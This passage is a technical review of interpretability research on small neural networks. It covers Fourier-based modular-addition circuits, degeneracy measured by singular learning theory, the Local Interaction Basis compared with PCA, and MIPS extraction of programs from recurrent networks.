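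The experiments covered multilayer perceptrons (layers of neurons without attention) and transformers with uniform or learned attention, each with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether the modulus was prime, composite or a power of two. In perceptrons, the researchers could replace the neurons in every layer with sums of waves in a and waves in b and keep perfect accuracy. In transformers, this worked only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b.

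The researchers first expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact theorem. Modulo 66, the networks did prefer frequencies that produce exact cosets. But they often learned just one such frequency alongside others that produced no exact cosets, and neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike. These results led the researchers to the approximate version.

### Discs and doughnuts

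*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025) followed this up by studying all the neurons of one frequency together. A simple neuron's two waves each have a starting angle. If the two angles are equal in every neuron, the group's values before the ReLU depend on only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). Plotted for all inputs, these quantities fill a disc, the same one the pizza algorithm uses. If the angles are independent, the group keeps all four waves separate, and the inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers prove that one of these two shapes must appear if the neurons are simple and their two angles follow the same distribution.

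The clock's circle, on which a point's position depends only on a + b, is impossible under these assumptions. The clock needs products of waves before the ReLU, and a simple neuron contains none. The case against the clock therefore depends on how well real neurons fit the model.

The networks mostly fit this account well. The researchers downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two principal components accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in a frequency group, as a disc requires. Perceptrons that added the two embeddings also produced discs, while those that received them side by side produced a torus. But with learned attention, some first-layer neurons also contained a wave in a + b, and the researchers describe attention as a weak extra source of nonlinearity.

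They also trained 703 networks of each of the four types on arithmetic modulo 59 and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. They compared the resulting distributions using a statistical distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while both were 0.17 to 0.21 away from the perceptrons with the torus.

Zhong and colleagues' measures give a more mixed result. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed them over every combination of a, b and c, neither measure perfectly separated the two kinds of transformer. The distance between the two kinds was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.77 for gradient symmetricity, a value the researchers label a very strong difference. Learned attention seems to change the computation in the direction Zhong and colleagues described, but not enough to produce two separate types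 of network.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues write in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that "clock" and "pizza" transformers both have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in a + b in later layers and in the logits. On this reading, "clock" and "pizza" describe stages of one computation.

### Why some networks use every frequency

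The number of frequencies also varies, by much more than logarithmic growth would account for. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and no embedding, which receive each number as a one-hot input (a list of zeros with a single 1), typically use every available frequency, a total of about half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful.

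*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why using every frequency can be best. The margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the logit for the correct answer and the highest logit for a wrong answer. Training with a very weak penalty on large weights favours the network with the largest margin for a given total weight size.

With a modulus of 113 and a weight of 1 on each of the 56 frequencies, the correct answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5. For a fixed total weight on the cosines, the average score of the wrong answers is the same for any choice of frequencies. The highest wrong score is therefore lowest when all the wrong answers tie. This happens only if every frequency has equal weight, so leaving one out raises the highest wrong score.

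Their theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, one-hot inputs, neurons that square their input, and at least 4(p − 1) neurons for a prime modulus p. In any such network with the largest possible margin, each neuron has a single frequency, and together the neurons cover every frequency. Memana's one-neuron counterexample has too few neurons for the theorem to apply.

The theorem also uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. A squaring neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, so this penalty rises in proportion to the output, and spreading the output over more frequencies does not increase it. Ordinary weight decay does not have this property for such neurons. In experiments modulo 71, squaring networks trained with the cubic penalty approached the predicted margin. ReLU networks trained with an ordinary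 penalty came fairly close to the predicted pattern, with about 90 percent of a typical neuron's power at one frequency.

Random initialisation leads to the same result. In the networks trained by He and colleagues, each neuron settles on its frequency almost independently of the others, so with 512 neurons and only 11 frequencies, every frequency is practically certain to appear.

In an idealised version of such a network, the logits have a tall peak at a + b and two false peaks about half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the main peak is at 14 and the false peaks are at 10 and 18. The false peaks come from a factor like the one in the pizza algorithm.

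*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that all frequencies also appear in one-hidden-layer networks that add three or five numbers. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found that networks use every frequency nearly equally when adding pairs of remainders, where each pair has one remainder modulo 3 and one modulo 5.

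It is less clear why an embedding changes this. Mehendale and Chopra found that perceptrons with one-hot inputs, trained modulo 97, spread their weights over most of the 48 frequencies. With stronger weight decay, the perceptrons generalised at step 2,300 instead of 10,100 but still did not concentrate their weights on a few frequencies. The researchers therefore attribute the difference to the architecture.

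*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a two-layer network that received its numbers in a fixed code made of three waves of different strengths. The network learned the waves one at a time, roughly from strongest to weakest. A one-hot input contains every frequency at equal strength, so it favours none. A trainable embedding can strengthen a few frequencies early in training, which gives them an advantage in all the neurons, since they all read from the same embedding. This could plausibly explain the switch, but McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why it occurs. Their theorem shows that a few frequencies are enough, but not why training stops at a few.

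Other design choices also affect how many frequencies a network uses. Recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, used six to eight in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025). In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changing only the learning rule raised the number of frequencies needed for 95 percent of full accuracy from 6.7 to 9.3, out of 15 available.

### Subtraction, multiplication and polynomials

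Subtraction looks like addition with one angle reversed, so a network might be expected to learn nearly the same circuit. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers modulo 97 and found that subtraction does produce a similar embedding, with a few strong frequencies. The rest of the network is different. They split the logits into waves at the key frequencies, waves at the other frequencies and a residual that no wave accounts for, then measured the loss with only some of these parts:

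| Parts of the logits kept | Loss, addition | Loss, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Keeping only the key frequencies lowers the loss for addition but raises it more than five-million-fold for subtraction, to a level where the network typically gives the right answer a probability of about one half. Furuta and colleagues point to "dependent" frequencies, which do not count as key but still increase the loss when removed. The residual appears to matter far more in their results, since restoring it repairs almost all the damage and restoring the other frequencies repairs little. Describing the subtraction network as a few independent circuits, one per key frequency, would therefore leave out something the network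 needs.

The circuits also transfer poorly. When the researchers froze the attention and neuron weights of a network trained on subtraction and retrained only the embedding and unembedding, the network failed to relearn subtraction. The same procedure did work between addition and multiplication, in both directions.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that multiplication networks run the clock algorithm on exponents. Furuta and colleagues had concluded from the ordinary Fourier transform that multiplication uses all frequencies. Ordering the numbers by exponent before taking the transform leaves only four to seven key frequencies for each of ten primes. Only about 80 percent of random starts modulo 113 gave this pattern.

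The same caution applies to Furuta and colleagues' results on polynomials, because they also used the ordinary Fourier transform. For a² + b², they found many frequencies in the embedding, mostly as cosines, but only a few in the output weights. The cosines arise because a number and its negative have the same square, so any wave in a² has the same value at a and −a and can be built from cosines alone. The bias towards cosines was also stronger for even powers than for odd ones, as expected from this symmetry. The network may be looking up squares in its embedding and then adding them with a few frequencies, much as an addition network would.

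Polynomials that reduce to a simple sum, such as (a + b)² and (a + b)³, were also easy to learn from 30 percent of the table. On a² + ab + b², networks reached only 34 percent accuracy with that much data and needed 80 percent of the table to generalise. On a³ + ab² + b, they reached 18 percent even when trained on 90 percent of the table. The networks that failed had no clear Fourier pattern.

### What "the same algorithm" means

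McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a set of connected points. Two programmers can implement breadth-first search with different data structures, and the algorithm is the same even though the machine code may look quite different. There is good evidence that addition networks share an algorithm in this sense. They represent numbers as waves, and the correct answer gets the highest overall score because it scores well at all of the network's frequencies.

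This description is also so broad that almost any accurate addition network built from single-frequency neurons would fit it, so finding that networks share it rules out few mechanisms. The researchers conjecture that approximate cosets will also explain networks trained on other groups, including networks that compose permutations, for which competing explanations already exist. Testing that conjecture would provide stronger evidence, because it was made before most of the relevant results.

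The differences between the logit formulas matter in practice. The pizza formula has an extra factor that makes a network least confident when a and b are nearly opposite on its circles, so someone who knows the network's frequencies can predict which sums it is most likely to get wrong. The clock formula gives no reason to expect errors on those sums.

The networks also differ in where they multiply the waves. With uniform attention, the ReLUs do all the multiplication, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network two of the four attention heads do part of it. Replacing learned attention with a uniform average would remove those heads' products from Nanda and colleagues' network, but would not change a network whose attention is already uniform. Key frequencies also vary between networks, so a circuit for frequency 14 in one may have no counterpart in another. Researchers who know the shared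 algorithm can look for waves, but they still have to analyse each network separately to find its circuits.

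## Why might a network's own coordinates hide its circuits?

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function, a property researchers call degeneracy. For example, if a ReLU neuron's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, nothing downstream changes. Attention heads have even more freedom, because two of a head's matrices affect the output only through their product, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product.

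Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that degeneracy, the existence of many equivalent settings of the weights, makes circuits hard to see. A network's final weights depend partly on its random starting point, so they mix the computation with arbitrary detail. A description that is the same for every equivalent setting would leave that detail out and should show the computation more plainly. Nanda and colleagues described the addition network plainly by recognising waves, but that only works when researchers know what to look for.

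### Counting the parameters that matter

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures degeneracy by how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss is less than ε above its lowest value. The learning coefficient is

λ = d log V(ε) / d log ε, in the limit as ε goes to 0

The volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^λ. If each of N parameters adds its own squared term to the loss, each has to stay within about √ε of its best value. The volume is then proportional to ε^(N/2), so λ is N/2. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use 2λ as the effective parameter count.

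Suppose a network has three parameters and its loss is w₁². Only w₁ has to stay close to zero, so the volume is proportional to √ε and the effective parameter count is 1. The other two parameters are free, and changing one leaves the other free.

The loss w₁²w₂² is less simple. Starting from (0, 0), either parameter can change alone without raising the loss, so both seem free and the effective count seems to be zero. But they can't both change at once. The points with zero loss form a cross, not a whole plane. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is

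4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

The logarithm grows too slowly to change the power of ε, so λ is ½ and the effective count is 1. The usual shortcut of counting directions in which the loss curves upward gives the wrong answer here, because all the second derivatives at (0, 0) are zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues adapt this measure to interpretability in two ways. They replace the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the mean squared difference between the altered and original networks' outputs, because networks with the same training loss can make different mistakes. They also keep ε small but above zero, because trained networks, including the addition network, contain noise. A weight change then counts as having no effect if it changes the outputs by less than the noise.

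The choice of ε can change the count. Take the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms both equal c⁴ at w = c. When ε is far above c⁴, the second term dominates, w can range over about ±ε^(1/4), and the effective count is ½. When ε is far below c⁴, the first term dominates, w can range over about ±√ε/c, and the count is 1. With c = 0.1, the change happens at a loss of around 0.0001. (The paper gives the crossover as c^(1/4), apparently a slip.) Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing ε, but Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using the variation between networks trained from different random starts when comparing such networks.

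### Measurements on addition networks

In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated effective parameter counts by sampling weights around trained solutions. Networks that had learned to add modulo p had counts of about 8p, twice the theoretical minimum for a single circuit. Networks trained on random tables, which they can only memorise, had counts that grew roughly with p². For tables of up to 25 by 25, the count was almost exactly the number of cells in the training set plus a constant, so each memorised cell added about one effective parameter.

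Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks learned between four and seven circular circuits at a modulus of 53, yet the estimates were all within about 10 percent of each other. If each circuit needed its own share of parameters, the estimate for seven circuits should be 75 percent higher than for four. Their explanation resembles the w₁²w₂² example. If a few of the circuits are enough for a low loss, the weights of the others can vary as long as those few stay intact. They note that this is too simple, because several circuits together achieve a much lower loss than it implies. The explanation also fits poorly with Nanda and colleagues' finding that removing any one key frequency raises the loss considerably.

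Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, found that the count depends strongly on network size. For networks with K neurons that square their inputs, they derived an effective count of K(3p − 1) for a typical solution, because each neuron has 3p weights and loses one degree of freedom to rescaling. Their estimates also grew in proportion to K, although networks of every width learned to add. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks, the count grew much more slowly than the network. So the count describes a particular network and doesn't give a fixed size for the addition algorithm.

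Singular learning theory predicts that Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, λ. With n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest score, which is roughly n times the loss plus λ log n. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the two is incomplete. In 100 of their training runs on addition modulo 53, the average coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved, which fits a move from memorising to a simpler solution. Their formulas do not predict this fall. The formula for memorising gives an effective count of at most pK, well below K(3p − 1), although the two aren't directly comparable because the memorising formula treats the incoming weights as fixed.

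### Three sources of freedom

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three structures in a network that create degeneracy, and each gives a way to remove connections from a description of the network.

Activations can be linearly dependent. Suppose the third neuron in a layer always equals the sum of the first two. A neuron in the next layer with incoming weights (2, 1, 3) receives 2f₁ + f₂ + 3f₃, which equals 5f₁ + 4f₂. Its weights could instead be (5, 4, 0), which removes one connection. This works for every neuron in the next layer, so each dependence lowers the effective number of connections by the width of that layer. A dependence that holds on the training data may fail on other inputs, though weight decay reduces this risk by pushing weights that have no effect towards zero.

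Jacobians can be dependent too. If the rest of the network uses only the sum of two quantities, p and q, then raising a weight into p and lowering the matching weight into q by the same amount doesn't change the output. In the coordinates p + q and p − q, every connection into p − q can be set to zero. Similarly, the addition network's logits respond to only about ten directions among its 512 neurons. This freedom is less certain than the previous one because the calculation relies on second derivatives, and higher-order terms can still raise the loss, as they do for w₁²w₂².

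The third source is ReLU neurons that are on for exactly the same inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronised. ReLUs normally make each neuron's own axis special, but synchronised neurons are an exception because they switch together and behave linearly whenever they are on. Suppose two of them output A = 2u + v and B = u + 2v when on, where u and v come from the previous layer. The combinations (2A − B)/3 and (2B − A)/3 equal u and v, so using them in place of A and B leaves two connections to the previous layer instead of four.

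A block of s synchronised neurons with independent inputs has s² degrees of freedom. Of these, s are the ordinary freedom to rescale each neuron, and the other s² − s can each be used to remove a connection. If a whole layer is synchronised, it only multiplies by a matrix. Attention heads with identical attention patterns can be mixed in a similar way.

The addition network may contain such a block. Nanda and Lieberum could not explain a group of its neurons that are on for every input. These neurons are synchronised because they are always on together, so other mixtures of them would work equally well. There may therefore be no reason for any single neuron to have a clear meaning.

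Bushnaq and colleagues show how to describe a network with dependent activations or synchronised neurons so that at least one interaction is missing for every effective parameter lost. Their method works layer by layer and assumes exact dependence, which real networks rarely have. They consider it too cumbersome for practical use.

### The interaction basis

Their practical proposal is the interaction basis, a new set of coordinates for each layer. It uses two matrices, both averaged over the training data. One records how the layer's activations vary together, and the other records how strongly the network's final outputs respond to changes in each direction. The method has three steps:

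1. Rotate and rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, dropping directions in which they don't vary at all.
2. Rotate again so that the new axes line up with the directions that most and least affect the outputs. This leaves the result of the first step intact, because a cloud that is equally wide in every direction looks the same after any rotation.
3. Drop the directions that have no effect on the outputs and rescale the rest.

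When two neurons' activations rise and fall together but the next layer uses only their difference, PCA ranks their sum first, while the interaction basis keeps only the difference.

If we stretch or skew a layer's coordinates and adjust the next weights to match, the method still finds the same interaction basis, apart from reflections, as long as no two directions affect the outputs equally. In an addition network, however, the cosine and sine of one frequency have nearly equal roles. The method should therefore be able to find the plane that contains a circle, but the axes it picks within that plane would be largely arbitrary.

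The derivation assumes that activations and Jacobians can be averaged separately and that layers can be treated separately, which Bushnaq and colleagues call strong assumptions. For purely linear networks, they prove that the basis connects each direction to at most one direction in the next layer, but they have no such guarantee for networks with ReLUs. Like PCA, the basis can't separate features in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues later tested a variant, the Local Interaction Basis, which is based on effects on the next layer instead of the final output.

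Averaging over the data also hides which weights are unnecessary on particular inputs. A weight may be essential for one sum and irrelevant to another, but it still looks necessary on average. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore looks for a way to split the weights into parts so that as few parts as possible are needed on each input.

### Why separate modules might have more freedom

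Bushnaq and colleagues also give a heuristic argument that degeneracy favours modular networks. If a network consists of two modules that don't interact, a harmless change in one can't affect the other, so their freedom adds up, as it does for the two free parameters in the w₁² example. If the modules are connected, a change that is harmless alone may do harm when the other module also changes, as with w₁²w₂². Other things being equal, weakly connected modules therefore give a network more freedom and a lower learning coefficient, so training should favour modular networks if it favours low coefficients.

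If one module influences the other through a few activations, changes inside the first module are guaranteed not to interfere with the second only if they leave those activations unchanged. Each connecting activation therefore reduces the freedom to change the first module.

The strength of a connection matters as well. If the connecting weight is w, an error in the activation raises the loss in proportion to w² times the error squared. Keeping this below ε means keeping the squared error below about ε/w². A weak connection thus allows larger errors, and one with w below √ε is too weak to matter. Between √ε and 1, the freedom that a connection removes is proportional to

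log(w/√ε)

If ε is one millionth, √ε is 0.001, so a weight of 0.1 is 100 times this threshold and a weight of 0.01 is 10 times it. Since log 100 is twice log 10, one connection of weight 0.1 removes as much freedom as two of weight 0.01. Adding the weights directly would make it equivalent to ten such connections. To find modules, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest dividing the interaction graph so that the sum of these logarithms over the connections between modules is as small as possible.

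The logarithmic rule assumes that the connections impose independent constraints and that each, at full strength, would remove about the same amount of freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues think full independence is rare and offer the rule as a first guess.

They are also cautious about the larger argument, which holds the weights between modules fixed when comparing networks. Varying those weights might add freedom that the argument doesn't count. Modularity might also raise the effective count for some other reason. There might be far more non-modular solutions than modular ones, or no modular solution with a low loss. They know of no strong reason why non-modular networks would have the advantage, but that isn't evidence that training produces modules.

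### Separate tasks behind mixed neurons

Experiments on recurrent networks show that parts of a network can be hard to see in individual neurons but separable in other coordinates. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and compared two of the tasks. One requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires it to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

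They looked for two groups of coordinates such that removing either group would damage one task and spare the other. A score measured this selectivity and penalised damage to the wrong task. The results depended on the activation function, which was either tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve) or softplus (a smoothed ReLU):

| Coordinates | Tanh network | Softplus network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 |
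| After a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| After a more general linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The tanh network shows no separate parts for the two tasks when it is divided by neuron. Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the score only to 0.08, so the problem was the neuron axes themselves. The softplus network was already fairly modular when divided by neuron, and there is evidence that neurons are also good units in some language models.

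Saha and colleagues found the new coordinates by training them to separate two known tasks, then tested them on separate data. Their method can confirm that two functions are separable, but only if someone names the functions first. The method also separates whole tasks, not the steps within a single computation.

### Turning a recurrent network into a program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used changes of coordinates to turn small recurrent networks into Python programs automatically. At each step, such a network combines its hidden state, a list of numbers, with the next input to get a new hidden state, and computes an output from that. If the update rule is linear, any invertible linear change to the hidden state, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the outputs the same, so the network's own coordinates are one choice among infinitely many.

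The method, MIPS, starts by searching for the smallest network that solves a task with perfect test accuracy. It then simplifies the weights:

1. It rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in every direction, which makes the next step numerically stable.
2. It changes coordinates so that the parts of the hidden state affect each other as little as possible.
3. It uses the remaining freedom to simplify how inputs enter the hidden state.
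4. It removes constant offsets that don't carry over to later steps.
5. It rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.

Next, MIPS looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. For example, if a hidden value takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values 1, 2, 4 and 5. It then writes the network's behaviour as a lookup table and searches for a short formula that reproduces it.

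The simplification makes the method obvious in programs extracted from networks trained to add the last five numbers in a list. Without it, the program has five variables with update rules such as "the new b is b − c − d − e + x + 480", where x is the current input. After simplification, each variable passes its value to the next, the current input goes into the first, and the output is a + b + c + d + e.

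On binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits, the output digit and the carry. The resulting program uses the standard method of adding column by column and carrying. The researchers used a program-verification tool and hand-written annotations to prove the program correct for all pairs of ten-digit binary numbers.

MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not. The researchers had left out tasks that their networks failed to learn, so 32 out of 62 measures how often extraction works on networks that already perform perfectly. Grouping the results by the kind of formula that Michaud and colleagues list for each task shows where the method works:

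| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 18 | 17 |
| Logical formula on bits | 15 | 10 |
| Other whole-number formula, found by search | 27 | 5 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

MIPS succeeded mostly on linear tasks, where changing coordinates can be most of what is needed. The tasks closest to modular addition were running totals modulo a fixed number, where MIPS succeeded for a modulus of 3 and failed for every modulus from 4 to 8.

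Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure in MIPS. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong entries in the lookup table. A person could still guess the rule, but the search requires an exact match. In other networks, such as those that find the most common number in a list, the hidden state holds continuous quantities that don't reduce to whole numbers or bits. The search for bits would also become impractical for larger hidden states, because MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to strings of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits and about 21 trillion for four.

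## How does the Local Interaction Basis work, and what did it find?

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) gives each layer of a network new coordinates that reflect how the layer's activations vary and how strongly they affect the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues developed it as a practical version of the interaction basis. They hoped that each feature in these coordinates would affect only a few features in the next layer, so that circuits would appear as clusters. LIB improved somewhat on PCA in small networks but revealed little about language models.

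### How the method chooses coordinates

LIB treats a network as a chain of layers, each of which depends only on the layer before it. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses the attention heads and neurons, so the researchers include a copy of the stream in each layer's activations. They also replace constant offsets with weights on an extra activation that always equals 1.

The first step is PCA. Let f(x) be a layer's activations on input x after subtracting their average. The method computes

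G = average over x of f(x) f(x)ᵀ = Uᵀ D U

where the rows of U are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix D holds the variance along each one. It drops directions with almost no variance, then rotates and rescales the rest:

f̃ = D^(−1/2) U f

Every coordinate of f̃ has variance 1, and no two are correlated. This remains true after any further rotation, so the rotation in the second step can depend only on the next layer.

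Let ĝ be the next layer's features in their own LIB coordinates. For each input, the Jacobian J(x) has the entries

J_ij(x) = ∂ĝ_i / ∂f̃_j

The method stacks the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix. With 1,000 inputs and 50 features in the next layer, the matrix has 50,000 rows. Its right singular vectors are directions in the current layer, ranked by how strongly the next layer responds to them. The same directions come from a much smaller matrix:

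M = average over x of J(x)ᵀ J(x) = Vᵀ Λ V

f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V f̃

The rows of V are the new directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the average squared response to each one. The method drops directions whose response is close to zero and stretches the others in proportion to their effect.

Because J uses the next layer's new coordinates, the calculation has to start at the output and work backwards. The output layer gets ordinary PCA axes without rescaling. In each earlier layer, the stretching makes the squared length of a small change, measured in the new coordinates, equal to the average squared change it causes in the next layer's new coordinates. A direction therefore ranks low if it strongly affects only features that hardly matter later in the network.

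For a single input, singular vectors give the sparsest possible connections between two layers. Different inputs have different Jacobians, so V is a compromise between them. Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved that it gives the sparsest connections over a whole dataset.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four equally common inputs produce the activations (f₁, f₂) = (7, 1), (5, 5), (−5, −5) and (−7, −1). The next layer computes ReLU(f₁ − 2f₂) and ReLU(2f₂ − f₁).

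The activations have a variance of 45 along the direction (2, 1) and 5 along the perpendicular direction (1, −2), so PCA ranks (2, 1) first, with 90 percent of the total variance. But moving along (2, 1) adds 2 to f₁ for every 1 it adds to f₂, which leaves f₁ − 2f₂ unchanged. The next layer uses only f₁ − 2f₂, so keeping only the first PCA axis would lose everything that layer uses.

LIB begins by rescaling both axes to a variance of 1:

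f̃₁ = (2f₁ + f₂)/15 and f̃₂ = (f₁ − 2f₂)/5

On the four inputs, each of these is either 1 or −1. Since f₁ − 2f₂ equals 5f̃₂, the Jacobian has rows (0, 5) and (0, 0) when the first ReLU is on, and rows (0, 0) and (0, −5) when the second is on. The stacked matrix has eight rows, and its first column contains only zeros. Averaging the squares gives

M = [0 0; 0 25]

The response to f̃₁ is zero, so LIB drops it. It multiplies f̃₂ by 5, the square root of 25, which gives a single feature equal to f₁ − 2f₂. (If the next layer is the output, PCA also rotates its axes, but this doesn't change M.)

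### From coordinates to circuits

The next task is to measure how much each feature contributes to each feature in the following layer. Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients, a standard way of dividing a function's output among its inputs. If F is the function from one layer's features to the next, the contribution of feature j to feature i on input x is

A_ij(x) = f̂_j(x) × ∫₀¹ ∂F_i/∂z_j dα, evaluated at z = αf̂(x)

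This scales all the features up together from zero to their actual values, averages the derivative along the way and multiplies it by the feature's value. The contributions to a feature add up to that feature's value. The edge in the interaction graph is the root mean square over the data:

E_ij = √(average over x of A_ij(x)²)

Squaring stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling. In the example, the contributions of f₁ − 2f₂ to the first ReLU are 5, 0, 5 and 0, so the edge has strength √12.5, or about 3.5.

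In a transformer, an exact calculation would need derivatives for every pair of positions in the text. The researchers instead give each output position a random sign, add up the signed outputs and differentiate the sum. The unwanted terms average out over many inputs.

The researchers test whether the edge from feature j to feature i in the next layer matters by removing the edge without removing either feature. They run the next layer once with feature j set to zero (its average, because the features are centred) and keep only the resulting value of feature i. They take all the other values from a normal run and pass the combination through the rest of the network. To measure how sparse the interactions are, they remove edges from weakest to strongest and find the smallest number they can keep while preserving a chosen accuracy. This number can be too high if an essential edge is ranked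 as weak, because the search then has to keep many unimportant edges ranked above it. Removing edges can also put the network into states that it never normally reaches.

Finally, the researchers look for modules with the Leiden algorithm, which groups the nodes of a graph so as to maximise a modularity score. Following their theory of degeneracy, they give each edge the weight w_ij = log(E_ij/ε), where ε is the strength of the weakest edge that the network needs. The score is

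Q = (1/2m) × sum over pairs in the same module of (w_ij − k_i k_j/2m)

where k_i is the total weight of node i's edges and m is the total weight of all edges. The term k_i k_j/2m estimates how strongly two nodes would connect if the edges were placed at random, so Q is high when modules have more internal connections than chance would produce. Multiplying this term by a "resolution" setting below 1 favours fewer, larger modules.

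### Five addition networks

Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' addition network, starting from different random weights. All five learned to add modulo 113 with perfect accuracy. For each network, the team drew interaction graphs using LIB and PCA, with nodes for the features after the embedding, after attention and just before the unembedding. The 512 neurons come between the last two of these layers and are not nodes, so the graphs don't directly test Nanda and colleagues' finding that most neurons use a single frequency.

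LIB's clearest advantage was that it left out features the network doesn't use. Just before the unembedding, PCA included many such features and LIB did not. The researchers acknowledge that this win is in one sense trivial, because running PCA after the unembedding would avoid the problem. The layer after attention has no such easy fix. They checked that layer's first 25 features in each graph by eye and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones, reporting around 14 with PCA (though they list 15) and 3 with LIB.

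Six of PCA's irrelevant features came from one network, and all six ranked 15th or lower. In the two-dimensional example, by contrast, PCA ranks an unused direction first.

LIB was no better at separating frequencies. The researchers took the ten highest-ranked features in each of the three layers and counted how many of these 30 had more than 90 percent of their variation explained by a single wave or product of waves:

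| Basis | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

LIB leads 74 to 68 overall, but trails 61 to 63 without network 4. In that network, its advantage came from the embedding layer. PCA can separate frequencies by itself if the network stores them in perpendicular directions at different strengths. When two frequencies have nearly equal strength, PCA may return mixtures of them instead of pure waves, which may have happened in network 4.

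The results for interactions were mixed. To keep accuracy above 99.9 percent, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the neurons in only three. In network 0, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the neurons. The older, global version of the basis, which measures every layer's effect on the final output, needed 131 and 82. The researchers preferred LIB because it requires less computation.

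In one network, the Leiden algorithm found modules that mostly matched the main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. The method was meant to recover circuits in this way, without anyone choosing a Fourier basis first. But Bushnaq and colleagues picked this network because it was the simplest of the five, and they lowered the resolution from the default of 1 to 0.5. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers conclude that the clustering does not work reliably.

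### How the paper describes these results

In the abstract, Bushnaq and colleagues write that LIB identifies "more computationally-relevant features that interact more sparsely" than PCA in the addition network and a small image classifier. The addition results support the claim about relevance, though the evidence from the middle layer is a rough count by eye. The same results support the claim about sparse interactions only across attention. The abstract does not mention that PCA needed fewer edges across the neurons in two of five networks.

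The conclusion also describes LIB's features in the small networks as more interpretable than PCA's. But at the start of their results, the researchers call the two "about as interpretable", which fits the table better.

Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the team did this work, made an even stronger claim in its announcement, that the basis for small networks contains "only computationally-relevant features". The three apparently irrelevant features in the addition networks contradict this, although a count by eye can include false positives. But Apollo Research also said in the announcement that the graph with clean modules was cherry-picked, and described the work as a whole as "mostly a negative result".

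### Animals and vehicles

LIB worked best on the image classifiers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each network had two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons and no attention. The networks reached 46.6 to 48.4 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 41 percent for a linear classifier on the raw pixels.

LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers in all five networks. In one network, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, even though the two hidden layers have up to 3,600 possible edges between them.

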